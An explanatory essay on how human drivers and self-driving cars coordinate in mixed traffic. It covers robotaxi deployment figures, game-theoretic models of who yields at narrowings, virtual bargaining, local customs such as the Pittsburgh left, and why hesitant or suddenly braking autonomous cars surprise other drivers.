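# Shared expectations and moral sense between human drivers and self-driving cars in mixed traffic

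## Human and self-driving cars on the same roads

In mixed traffic, human-driven and self-driving cars share roads, as they already do in several American and Chinese cities. Human drivers avoid collisions partly by obeying the law and partly by relying on what they expect of each other. Those expectations formed over a century when every car had a human driver. Self-driving cars will have to fit in with the existing laws and expectations unless these change to accommodate them.

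Suppose two drivers, Anna and Ben, meet on a residential street where parked vehicles on Anna's side leave room for only one car to pass. In many countries the driver with the obstruction on her side waits, so Anna slows and pulls in behind the parked vehicles. Ben sees her slow, takes this to mean she is giving way, and drives through with very little room to spare. He may lift a finger from the wheel to thank her. The exchange takes about five seconds and is routine for both drivers.

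Ben assumes that Anna has seen him, that she knows who normally waits, that she would rather lose a few seconds than risk damaging a wing mirror, and that she will stay put now that she has pulled in. Anna assumes that Ben will use the gap she has left him and will not stop halfway along it. Each also assumes that the other is making such assumptions. Ben's speed, for example, makes sense only if he thinks Anna expects him to come through. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) describes dealings on the road as governed by explicit rules, such as turn signals, and implicit ones, such as body language, and Ben and Anna rely on both at the narrowing.

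If a driverless car were in Anna's place, its sensors would very probably have detected Ben. But he would have no face to check, and he would not know whether the software follows the local habit about parked vehicles or how long the car will wait before it classifies the road as clear.

### Which cars count as self-driving

Engineers classify cars on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the person is still the driver and must watch the road. At Level 3, the software drives in set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its limits, which may be a district, a type of road or a kind of weather. A Level 5 car could drive itself without those limits, but nobody sells one.

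A self-driving car here means one whose software does all the driving in at least some places or conditions. This includes Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2, which accounts for most of the automation on the road. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* cites a Chinese ministry official as saying that 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. Software may keep these cars in their lane, but a person is responsible for what they do, and other drivers are trying to predict what that person will do.

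*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) counts a Level 3 car as automated only while its automated mode is on. That seems the right rule, but it means the same car can be human-driven at one junction and self-driving at the next, often with no outward sign of the change. For now the problem is small. China approved its first two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*, one may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing.

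So the self-driving car that an ordinary driver is likely to meet today is a robotaxi, a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers.

### Where driverless services run in late 2026

The main American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo says it serves 15 metropolitan areas and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) puts the growth at around 50 million miles a quarter and reports that, by the company's own comparison, the cars have far fewer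 injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets.

Waymo's 200 million miles a year is a lot for a robotaxi company, but Americans drive somewhat more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in sixteen thousand. Its cars are concentrated in certain places, so a driver in San Francisco may pass several on the way to work, while most Americans have never shared a road with one.

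The largest service in China is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of October, 34 million of them in the third quarter, and a presence in 30 cities worldwide. The 30 cities appear to include places where Apollo Go is still testing, such as London. The autonomous kilometres include those driven with a safety operator on board. Of the roughly 350 million that Baidu had reported by the summer, about 240 million were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The comparable figure for Waymo is about 436 million kilometres.

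Pony.ai, a smaller Chinese rival, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. Self-driving traffic also includes vehicles other than taxis. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* lists delivery vehicles, minibuses, street sweepers and patrol vehicles among the 1,500 or more test vehicles in Beijing's demonstration zone. The International Energy Agency counted commercial robotaxi services in 11 Chinese and 10 American cities in March 2026, according to Pplware's *China dá luz verde à Xpeng e à Volkswagen*.

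Robotaxi services have had setbacks as they have grown. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in the roads of Wuhan, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt, and police provisionally blamed a system fault. Apollo Go suspended its service across the city. San Vicente reports that China resumed authorising robotaxis in July, after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts, FintecDaily found. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after incidents involving construction zones and highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market where it sold them, from the San Francisco Bay Area to Miami, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways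 after ban in California*.

Where and when self-driving cars run matters more to other drivers than how many there are in total. In Wuhan, they went from common to absent overnight, then returned at the edges of the city. People cannot easily settle what to expect of cars that come and go like this, or that may use the freeway one week and not the next.

### How long the mixture will last

Cars last a long time, and that alone guarantees decades of mixed traffic. In round figures, Americans own 290 million cars and light trucks and buy 16 million new ones a year. Suppose that every new one from tomorrow were self-driving, and that each pushed one human-driven car off the road. Replacing the fleet would take

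290 million ÷ 16 million per year ≈ 18 years.

That is the fastest case, because it assumes that owners always scrap the oldest car first and that no self-driving car wears out or gets written off in the meantime. At the other extreme, if owners scrapped cars at random regardless of age, the human-driven share after *t* years would be about e^(−t/18). Half the fleet would still have a human driver after twelve and a half years, and a tenth would after forty-one.

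Real scrapping falls somewhere between oldest-first and random, and the average age of the fleet gives a rough check. In a fleet of steady size, oldest-first scrapping would produce an average age of about 9 years, and random scrapping about 18. The average American car is nearly 13 years old. So the last human-driven cars would stay on the road well past the eighteenth year, even on the very unrealistic assumption that carmakers switched to self-driving cars tomorrow.

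Robotaxis could speed up the shift to self-driving cars, because the mix of traffic a driver meets depends on miles driven rather than cars owned. Waymo's mileage divided by its fleet size comes to around 50,000 miles per car per year, more than four times the American average. If large numbers of people gave up their own cars for robotaxis, self-driving cars' share of miles would grow much faster than their share of all cars.

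No serious forecaster expects that to happen soon. Goldman Sachs Research expects the world's commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to 1 million in 2030 and 6 million in 2035, according to April 2026 figures reported in the Global Times article on driverless taxi development. That would mean adding about a million robotaxis a year in the early 2030s, a little above 1 per cent of the roughly 90 million new vehicles sold worldwide each year. The share would be somewhat higher once operators start replacing worn-out cars. The forecast leaves out self-driving cars that private owners might buy, but it also requires the fleet to multiply more than a hundredfold in the five years to 2030, which looks bold after the year just described.

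Human-driven cars may also never disappear. Lorente and colleagues treat it as an open question whether self-driving cars will ever fully replace them. Level 4 cars drive themselves only within certain limits, and extending those limits to every farm track and snowbound pass may never be profitable. Some people will want to keep driving. A country could also settle permanently for Level 3 cars, which pass control back and forth with a human driver. Human and automated driving would then be mixed within individual cars as well as between them.

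### What drivers expect of each other

Suppose that Anna pulls out at the narrowing just as Ben reaches the gap. Ben is startled because she has broken a predictive expectation, which is a belief about what another road user will do. He is also angry and blames her, because she has broken a normative expectation, a belief about what another road user ought to do. The distinction comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), though she calls predictive expectations "empirical" and defines normative ones differently. For her, a normative expectation is a person's belief that others think he ought to behave in a certain way and may punish him if he does not.

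What people expect other drivers to do often differs from what they think those drivers should do. Someone who sees drivers run the light as it turns red at the same junction every morning expects them to do it again tomorrow, but she still thinks badly of them. A driver who stops on a clear main road to let a stranger out of a side street does something nobody predicted, and the stranger waves in thanks.

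The gap between predictive and normative expectations has practical consequences for software. Rahmani and colleagues describe behaviour cloning, the simplest way of teaching a program to drive from examples. Engineers collect pairs of situations and human actions, then fit the program so that its own actions differ as little as possible from the recorded ones. Such data are a good source for predictive expectations but contain much less about normative ones, because a recording of a car cutting into a queue looks the same whether or not the people in the queue were furious.

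Some expectations need hardly any moral backing. A convention, such as driving on the right, is a settled way of solving a coordination problem that each party follows because the others do. Driving on the left would work equally well, as it does in Britain, but nobody gains by keeping left once everyone else keeps right. The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) is the classic analysis of the idea.

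Waiting on the obstructed side of the street is partly a convention, since a town where the driver on the clear side waited would get along fine. But a driver in a hurry can gain by barging through a narrowing, whereas no one gains by driving on the wrong side of a motorway. The habit therefore depends on disapproval as well as everyone's wish to coordinate. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules of this kind, which people follow because they believe that others follow them and think everyone should.

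### Two readings of "shared moral sense"

Drivers share a moral sense if they have similar expectations about what road users will do and what they owe one another, and similar judgements about what is fair, careless or rude. People who say that self-driving cars need to share this sense may be making a weak claim or a strong one.

On a thin reading, the parties need to agree only on who will do what. Ben has to know that the car in Anna's place will wait, and the car has to predict correctly that Ben will come through. Accurate prediction on one side and readable behavior on the other would be enough, and engineers can measure both. The software would not need to represent fairness or courtesy.

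On a thick reading, the parties also need similar judgements of what road users owe each other. If Anna has already waited for four cars and a fifth is closing up behind them, many drivers would say that it is now her turn and that the fifth driver is being selfish if he follows the others through. A self-driving car in Anna's place, with only the thin kind of agreement, might predict that the fifth driver will push through, as fifth drivers usually do, and so wait for him and then for the sixth. This would cause no collision, but the people stuck behind the car would feel that it had misjudged what was fair. There is further dispute about whether a car must be able to make that judgement itself or need only behave as if its designers had made it. Here the case for the thick reading relies heavily on situations that no habit covers.

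The expectations at a narrowing in the road affect every encounter and help determine whether an emergency arises at all. They are separate from the well-known dilemma about whom a self-driving car should hit when a crash is unavoidable, which concerns one car's choice in a rare emergency, after coordination has already failed.

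## How drivers settle who goes first

Anna and Ben passed each other easily because both knew that the driver with parked vehicles on her side waits. That habit doesn't help when vehicles are parked on both sides of the street. If no sign gives either driver priority and both cars reach the gap at the same moment, one has to go and the other has to wait, but each would rather go. Game theorists call this kind of problem chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

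### The cost of having no convention

Suppose each driver chooses to go or wait without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, but they can be read as seconds of delay, with a crash counting as a very long delay.

| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes** | 1,000 each | Anna 0, Ben 4 |
| **Anna waits** | Anna 4, Ben 0 | 10 each |

The table has two stable outcomes, one in which Anna goes while Ben waits and one in which Ben goes while Anna waits. In either case, a driver who changed only his or her own choice would be worse off, so game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium. But nothing in the table favors one over the other, and the drivers cannot talk to each other.

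There is also an equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, in which each leaves the choice to chance. If Ben goes with probability *p*, Anna can expect a cost of

1000*p* if she goes, and

4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p* if she waits.

She has no reason to prefer going or waiting when 1000*p* = 10 − 6*p*, which gives *p* = 10/1006, or about 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to Ben, so each driver goes in about one encounter in a hundred. Both wait in about 98 per cent of encounters (0.99 × 0.99). In nearly all the rest, exactly one driver goes, and about one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash. Each driver loses just under 10 on average.

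When a convention settles who goes first, one driver loses nothing and the other loses 4. Even a driver who lost 4 every time would lose less than half as much as she does without a convention. Extra caution does not help. If drivers have no convention and the loss from a crash is 10,000 instead of 1,000, each driver goes only once in a thousand encounters, and both wait 99.8 per cent of the time.

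Real drivers can watch each other move instead of choosing at random. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, tested how much watching helps. They had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes became one. The drivers could see both cars from above on a screen but could not see or hear each other, and the experimenters told them that neither had the right of way. In the 90 trials that gave neither driver an advantage in position or speed, each side went first about half the time. These trials took the longest to resolve and produced five collisions, the most of any condition.

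A small lead usually settled who went first. Of the ten conditions that gave the drivers unequal starts, five ended the same way in every trial for every pair, and the quickest to resolve were those in which one driver was simply ahead. Being ahead therefore served as a convention, although nobody had told the drivers to treat it as one. The collision count is a poor guide to real roads because the only penalty for a crash was a 20-second wait.

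### Why prediction goes round in a circle

Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2019) argue in *Negotiating the traffic* that if Anna and Ben are each trying to predict what the other will do, Anna cannot settle on an action by prediction alone, because her prediction depends on what Ben predicts about her.

Circular reasoning about what the other driver will do is especially awkward in a game of chicken, such as when two cars meet at a narrowing. Suppose Anna expects Ben to drive through, so she should wait. But Ben may expect the same of her, in which case he will wait and she should go. If he has followed that reasoning too, he will go and she should wait after all. Each extra step reverses the answer. Two drivers who think equally far ahead reach the same conclusion, so they either both stop or both go and crash.

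Cruder predictions also fail. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes two automated cars meeting where the road narrows, each predicting that the other will hold its speed. Both stop before the narrow section and stay there. A planner can avoid this deadlock by accounting for how the cars influence each other.

Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Unwritten rules* that people who care about each other's outcomes still have to work out what the other will do. Two courteous drivers who each wave the other through are as stuck as two selfish ones.

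### Virtual bargaining

Misyak, Chater and their colleagues propose that people use "virtual bargaining" to avoid going in circles trying to predict each other's predictions. Instead of asking "What will the other driver do?", a driver asks "What would we agree to if we could talk about it?" If the answer is obvious to both drivers, each can do their part without speaking.

The process starts from the drivers' common knowledge, which consists of facts that both know, that each knows the other knows, and so on. If Anna has noticed an ambulance coming up behind her and Ben has not, they will imagine different negotiations and may both pull out.

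Next, the drivers rule out agreements that leave one of them open to exploitation. *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021) defines this test precisely. Each party considers what she gets if both keep the agreement and what she gets if she keeps it while the other does whatever suits him best, then judges the agreement by the worse result. An agreement is feasible if neither party could improve that result by changing only their own part. "Anna waits and Ben goes" passes, because the worst a selfish Ben would do to Anna is go. "Both wait" fails, because either driver could do better by going.

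If several feasible agreements remain, the theory uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash to choose between them. The formula multiplies the two parties' gains, measured against having no agreement, and selects the agreement with the largest product. In an example from Melkonyan and colleagues, each party gets 2 without an agreement. An agreement that gives them 7 and 9 has a product of 5 × 7 = 35, while one that gives them 8 each has a product of 6 × 6 = 36. The formula therefore selects the even split, although both agreements total 16.

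We can treat the random equilibrium, in which each driver loses about 10, as the result of failing to agree at the narrowing. If Ben goes first, he gains 10 relative to that outcome and Anna gains 6, so the product of their gains is 60. It is also 60 if Anna goes first. Now suppose Ben is driving a loaded lorry uphill, so that he loses 8 instead of 4 by waiting for Anna. The product is then only 10 × 2 = 20 if Anna goes first, but still 60 if Ben does. Both drivers can see that the lorry should go first, even if nobody taught them a rule about lorries on hills. The theory's main attraction is that it works without such rules, since drivers constantly meet layouts they have never seen.

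The formal theory considers only gains and losses, as Misyak and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot settle the original tie, in which both drivers stand to lose the same amount. Their informal account breaks the tie with precedent, using past bargains as a court uses past judgments. If drivers on this street have always settled the matter one way, and both drivers know it, that solution stands out from the equally good alternative.

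The direct evidence for virtual bargaining comes from the laboratory. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, had 18 students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. The students defected 92.5 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added a third option of cooperating and paying a small fee for a "boobytrap" that would heavily penalise a partner who defected. The students set the trap 21.7 per cent of the time, and defection fell to 8.9 per cent. Standard theory predicts that defection would continue, because plain cooperation always earns slightly more than setting the trap and so nobody would pay for it.

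That fits the idea that people look for agreements in which neither side can exploit the other. But the sample was small, and Misyak and Chater discuss other explanations, such as players wanting each other to do badly or random variation in their choices. The students also had as long as they liked to choose cells in a table, while a driver may have two seconds to decide whether to brake.

### Signals that change their meaning

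Drivers have few ways to communicate with each other: indicators, headlights, the horn, hand waves and the way they move the car. Chater and colleagues use a set of overtaking cases to show that these signals have no fixed meaning.

In a country that drives on the left, car A has to pull into the opposite lane to pass an obstruction while car C is coming the other way. C naturally has priority because it is staying in its lane, but it is moving slowly, so A could get past first unless C speeds up. C then indicates left. If the only side road is beside the stretch that A needs, A can infer that C is about to drive into that space, so A should wait. If there is also a small driveway that C will reach earlier, the same signal may mean that C is about to leave the road, in which case A can go.

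Or C might flash its headlights. This could mean "after you" or "look out, I'm coming", and A has to work out which from local habit and whether C is slowing down. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, but many flash to give way, so a newcomer who had learned only the official meaning would misread them.

Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, describes a laboratory task in which a signal changes its meaning just as completely. Two players share the points they gain by opening boxes that hold bananas and lose by opening boxes that hold scorpions. One player knows what is in each of three boxes and can place a single token on one of them. Her partner then decides which boxes to open. When both know there is only one banana, the token marks it and means "open this". When both know there are two bananas and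 one scorpion, players typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, so the token means "leave this one alone". They do this with strangers and without discussion. *Instantaneous Conventions* found that players still used the reversed signal, but less often, when the experimenters gave them no feedback.

Chater and colleagues conclude that writing a complete list of rules for such encounters would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Their examples show why giving each signal a fixed meaning would not be enough, because a driver has to interpret a turn indicator in context, such as whether there is a driveway nearby. The examples are only illustrations, so they do not show how often signals are ambiguous in ordinary traffic.

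### Other explanations

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York on a given day if the two had not agreed on a time or place. The most popular choice was noon at Grand Central Station. Many other places would have worked just as well, but the station stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that.

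Focal points can break some ties that the bargaining formula cannot. For example, both drivers can notice that the parked vehicles are all on one side, or that one car has a slight lead. Focal points work less well when the drivers want different things, since a lorry driver halfway up a hill cares more about who goes first than about which solution stands out. Misyak and colleagues cite evidence that focal points lose much of their explanatory power when the payoffs are lopsided.

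According to another theory, team reasoning, people ask "What should we do?" and then play their part in whatever is best for the group. This explains experiments in which two players win a large prize if both choose one option and a small prize if both choose another. Almost everyone chooses the option with the large prize, although players can't quite prove that they should by reasoning about each other's reasoning. Virtual bargaining predicts the same choice, and Misyak and colleagues regard it as a close relative of team reasoning.

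The theories predict different choices when the largest total is shared very unevenly. Misyak and Chater compare an outcome worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other with an outcome worth 5 to each. A team that wanted the largest total would choose the first, but two bargainers would settle on the second. Suppose a driver is waiting to leave a side street as a long stream of cars passes. Letting her out would delay each of twenty drivers by three seconds, so the group might lose less time if she waited for the entire stream. She would never agree to that arrangement if it happened every morning, and in practice somebody usually lets her out.

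*Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model of a driver and a pedestrian that does not rely on an imagined agreement between them. Each simulated person repeatedly estimates the value of a small change of speed if the other goes first and if the other goes second. They judge how likely each outcome is from what would suit the other person and how that person is moving, and change speed only when enough evidence has built up. Each estimate uses the one from a moment earlier along with new observations, which keeps the calculation from becoming circular.

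The researchers wanted the model to reproduce five behaviours seen in real traffic. For example, a driver giving way often brakes harder than necessary and stops well short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to step out. A driver who does not intend to give way may speed up. Simpler versions of the model, such as one that looked only half a second ahead, never stopped short. Only a version that combined all the main components produced all five behaviours.

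Markkula and colleagues then used 7,200 road-crossing trials by 60 people in virtual reality to choose between the more complex versions. Without further fitting, the version they chose also predicted fairly well who would go first in 1,280 simulator encounters between real drivers and pedestrians. Much less data about road users supports virtual bargaining.

Their evidence still concerns drivers and pedestrians, not two drivers. The simulated drivers also sped up less than human drivers do when claiming priority, and some versions of the model got stuck at a standstill. More importantly for Anna and Ben, the model includes a fixed penalty for breaking a priority rule, so it can show how a rule affects the next few seconds, but not why people have that rule or how they would settle a case the rule doesn't cover.

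Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, explain decisions to turn left across oncoming traffic by a similar build-up of evidence. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often, but took longer to decide when the oncoming car would take longer to arrive. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, model merging using the risk each driver perceives and the communication between the drivers, without assuming that either is rational.

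These theories may well describe different parts of the same encounter. A driver can notice the parked vehicles, have a rough sense of what would be reasonable, and then adjust her speed in the final seconds as evidence comes in. The psychological models are the best supported for those final seconds. Virtual bargaining is more useful for explaining how people handle situations they have no habit for, and why they mind when someone breaks an unspoken agreement.

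### Turns, thanks and anger

A driver who pushes in breaks a normative expectation, and other drivers get angry. Misyak and colleagues suggest that such expectations come from virtual bargains, meaning what people would have agreed to. In their account, these bind people much as real bargains do, so people know they ought to keep them. They also suggest that many moral feelings respond to whether someone kept a bargain rather than to how things turned out. That seems right about traffic, where a queue-jumper may delay the driver behind him by only two seconds and she may still be angry hours later.

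The best everyday example is a zipper merge, in which two lanes become one and cars from each lane take turns. Using the numbers in the table, a driver who goes first half the time and waits the other half loses 2 per encounter on average, and no driver bears the whole loss. But equal sharing alone doesn't explain why drivers alternate one by one, because the lanes could also share the road equally by sending ten cars from the left and then ten from the right.

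An argument from Melkonyan and colleagues about two farmers suggests why a driver might let another car in at a merge. The farmers could help each other with the harvest on alternate days, or one could help for the first half and the other for the second. The second plan is risky because the farmer who gets help first may then leave without returning it. If they alternate days, a farmer who cheats gains at most one day's help. Similarly, a driver who lets one car in risks very little. If a second car follows closely behind the first, she can see at once that it isn't taking turns and close the gap.

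A driver who closes the gap risks a scraped door to keep out someone she will never meet again. If she cared only about her own journey, she would do better to let him in. Melkonyan and colleagues show that in their model, if people can reconsider their agreement at every moment, threats to enforce it are empty and cooperation breaks down. If people hold to what they would have agreed at the start, even when enforcing it leaves them worse off, the threats are believable and others mostly cooperate. On this account, other drivers' readiness to get angry protects the queue, and a car that always gave way would not help to protect it.

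People object to broken agreements from a very young age. Melkonyan and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds protested when a puppet announced one action and then did another. They accept that bargaining may not explain all such reactions and that some people may simply like punishing cheats.

Thanking other drivers is consistent with this account. Ben lifts a finger from the wheel to acknowledge that Anna accepted a loss of 4 so that he would lose nothing. Chater notes that someone who fails to follow an apparent agreement can come across as rude or socially inept, even if he has only misunderstood. A driver who stops at a merge when it is his turn to go irritates the people behind him, even though he is not being selfish.

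Virtual bargaining has a serious problem as a theory of fairness, though, because people sometimes agree to things only because the other party is stronger. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes "would the other person agree if I do X?" as a question that people can ask before acting, but a yes doesn't show that X is fair. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives the example of a gangster and his sidekick approaching a restaurant table, where both know that the gangster will take the best seat.

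The same thing can happen at the narrowing. Suppose each driver again loses 4 by waiting, but Ben's lorry is so solid that he would lose only 50 in a crash, while Anna would still lose 1,000. Having no agreement is now a little less bad for him than for her. The product of gains is about 53 if Ben goes first and 49 if Anna does, so the virtual bargain favours Ben. Many drivers would predict that outcome and still call it bullying. What people would agree to is often what they owe each other, but it doesn't determine what they owe.

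### Customs that stop at the border

Rules and customs for merging where a lane ends differ from place to place. German law requires drivers to take turns just before the road narrows. Britain's Highway Code recommends merging in turn only at very low speeds and where it is safe and appropriate. Minnesota's transport department has spent years encouraging drivers to use both lanes up to the merge, because many of them move over early and resent anyone who drives past. A driver who stays in the closing lane until the end may therefore be following the law in Germany but seem to be cheating to drivers queuing in Minnesota.

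Some customs contradict the law. TribLive's *Pittsburgh Left seen by many as a local right* describes a driver waiting at the front of a line at a red light to turn left, who cuts across the oncoming lane as soon as the light turns green. The first oncoming driver, who wants to go straight, may wait patiently, brake hard or hit the turning car. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *I'm still wondering about the Pittsburgh Left*, the manoeuvre is technically illegal because the state driver's manual requires left-turners to give way to oncoming traffic.

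Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?* calls the custom's origins murky and mentions a possible link to the layout of the city's original streets. Virtual bargaining might explain why the custom has lasted. On a street with one lane in each direction, a left-turner who waits for a gap can hold up everyone behind her until the light changes. Letting her go first delays the oncoming driver by perhaps two seconds. If all these drivers could discuss it at the red light, they might well agree to let her go, especially since each of them will want to turn left another day.

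But a bargain between drivers can leave out other people, such as a pedestrian who may step off the kerb to cross the side street just as the left-turner hurries round the corner. It also depends on the oncoming driver knowing the custom. A visitor who doesn't know it has good reason to accelerate when he sees a green light and an empty junction.

Pittsburgh has redesigned at least one intersection to discourage the Pittsburgh left. In 2020 the city changed the signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue to give pedestrians a three-second head start and let traffic go straight along 40th Street before left-turners, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh's newly redesigned intersection is decidedly anti-Pittsburgh Left*. PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, says the new flashing yellow arrow means that left-turners must give way to oncoming traffic and pedestrians, then proceed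 with caution. A driver who tried the Pittsburgh left there would turn into cars that were already moving.

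## Why self-driving cars surprise other drivers, and the crashes that follow

A driver who grows up in Pittsburgh learns about the left turn at the green light, like most local driving habits, by watching other drivers. Much of what she learns contradicts the driver's manual. People roll through stop signs when nobody is coming, drive a little over the limit and follow each other more closely than they should. She has spent years learning to predict drivers who do these things, so she may misjudge a self-driving car that obeys the manual.

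### Cars that optimise and drivers who do well enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Most people drive this way. A commuter wants to arrive roughly on time without a crash or a fine, and once her driving achieves that, she has little reason to refine it. She may brake late, accelerate hard and ignore a rule that seems pointless at six in the morning.

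Engineers usually design self-driving cars to compare possible movements, score each one on factors such as safety, travel time and fuel use, and choose the one with the best score. The resulting car accelerates gently, waits longer behind cyclists before overtaking, stops completely at every stop sign and gives way whenever the law requires it.

Either driving style would work if everyone shared it. But suppose Ben is behind a self-driving car that is waiting to turn right into a busy road. He looks left, sees a gap he would take, and assumes the car in front is taking it. He accelerates while still looking left and hits the back of the self-driving car, which has not moved.

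Ben could learn that self-driving cars wait for larger gaps, but he would still need his old expectations for human drivers. He would have to choose between the two sets within a second or two, which is hard because a driver's expectations are mostly habits, and habits work because he doesn't have to think about them. With a Level 3 car, he may not even be able to tell which set applies.

The contrast between optimisers and satisficers dates from the mid-2010s, when developers generally programmed their cars to follow traffic rules very strictly. It explains less today because companies have since made their cars more assertive. The best movement also depends on what the software is designed to minimise, which could include confusion for the driver behind. Optimising doesn't explain why a car would brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which is an error the driver behind can't predict.

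### Hesitation on film

Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, and his colleagues Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed the best-known recordings of self-driving cars confusing people. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while riding in the cars. They studied selected sequences closely to explain how encounters went wrong, but didn't measure how many did.

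In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises, explaining that the car is self-driving.

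The family interpreted the car's movements sensibly. A human driver who slows down near people at the kerb has usually seen them and may be about to give way. If she then stays stopped for 11 seconds, she has surely given way. The car slowed and stopped as a driver giving way would, but no one had decided to let the family cross, or at least the software did not keep to that decision.

Self-driving cars cause similar confusion at American four-way stops, where the driver who arrives first goes first. When two drivers arrive at nearly the same time, they use small movements to work out who goes next, such as creeping forward to claim the turn. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports Brown's observation that self-driving cars stop and then take a very long time to go. When one finally moves, it sometimes moves at the same moment as another car and stops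 again. The other driver can read the wait as yielding, the movement as claiming the turn and the second stop as yielding again, so she still doesn't know whether to go.

Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, filmed self-driving shuttle buses from on board and found that people had trouble making sense of a bus that stopped suddenly. She argues that stopping while the software processes the scene is not neutral, because people around the bus have to respond. If some of them have already made room for the bus to go, she thinks it should accelerate promptly and take the space.

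In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) says that the self-driving cars in his team's recordings most often responded to unusual situations by halting. Some of these situations were trivial, such as a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place. He traces the problem to the software, which represents the world by sorting what the sensors detect into categories such as "car" and "pedestrian". These categories leave out much of what a human driver would notice, such as whether a pedestrian is running for a bus or marching in a demonstration. Brown also thinks new kinds of unusual situations will keep appearing, whereas developers tend to assume they can eventually deal with every kind.

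These recordings are now mostly of historical interest. People who film their rides are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one, so even in 2023 the videos could not show how common the problem was. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and one of the main companies at the time, lost its California permit that autumn and no longer runs robotaxis. Waymo's researchers were then comparing its cars with human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles, and by mid-2026 the cars had driven 38 times that distance. Brown was still describing hesitation at four-way stops in February 2026, but the university's article doesn't date the recordings behind that remark. Hesitation is probably still a weakness, but today's cars may not hesitate as often as those in the videos.

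### Stops with no visible reason

When a driver sees brake lights ahead, she looks for the reason. If a car has stopped for a pedestrian, she can often see the pedestrian and judge how hard to brake. She has no such cue when a self-driving car brakes for something that doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

Stops like these have injured test drivers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation based on records from America's workplace safety agency. Test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the software had often reacted to debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors also described the software shutting down and stopping the car abruptly. Engadget adds that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that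 self-driving cars made dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road.

These injuries show that unnecessary braking can be hard enough to injure someone inside the car. Braking that hard leaves the driver behind very little time to react. The injuries happened during testing, which companies do partly to find such faults before the public encounters them, so they do not show how often a robotaxi with passengers brakes unnecessarily.

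Other sudden stops happen because a Level 4 car is only allowed to drive in certain places. A human driver who takes a wrong turn onto a motorway will usually carry on to the next exit, but a self-driving car may not be allowed to, in which case its software has to stop it somewhere.

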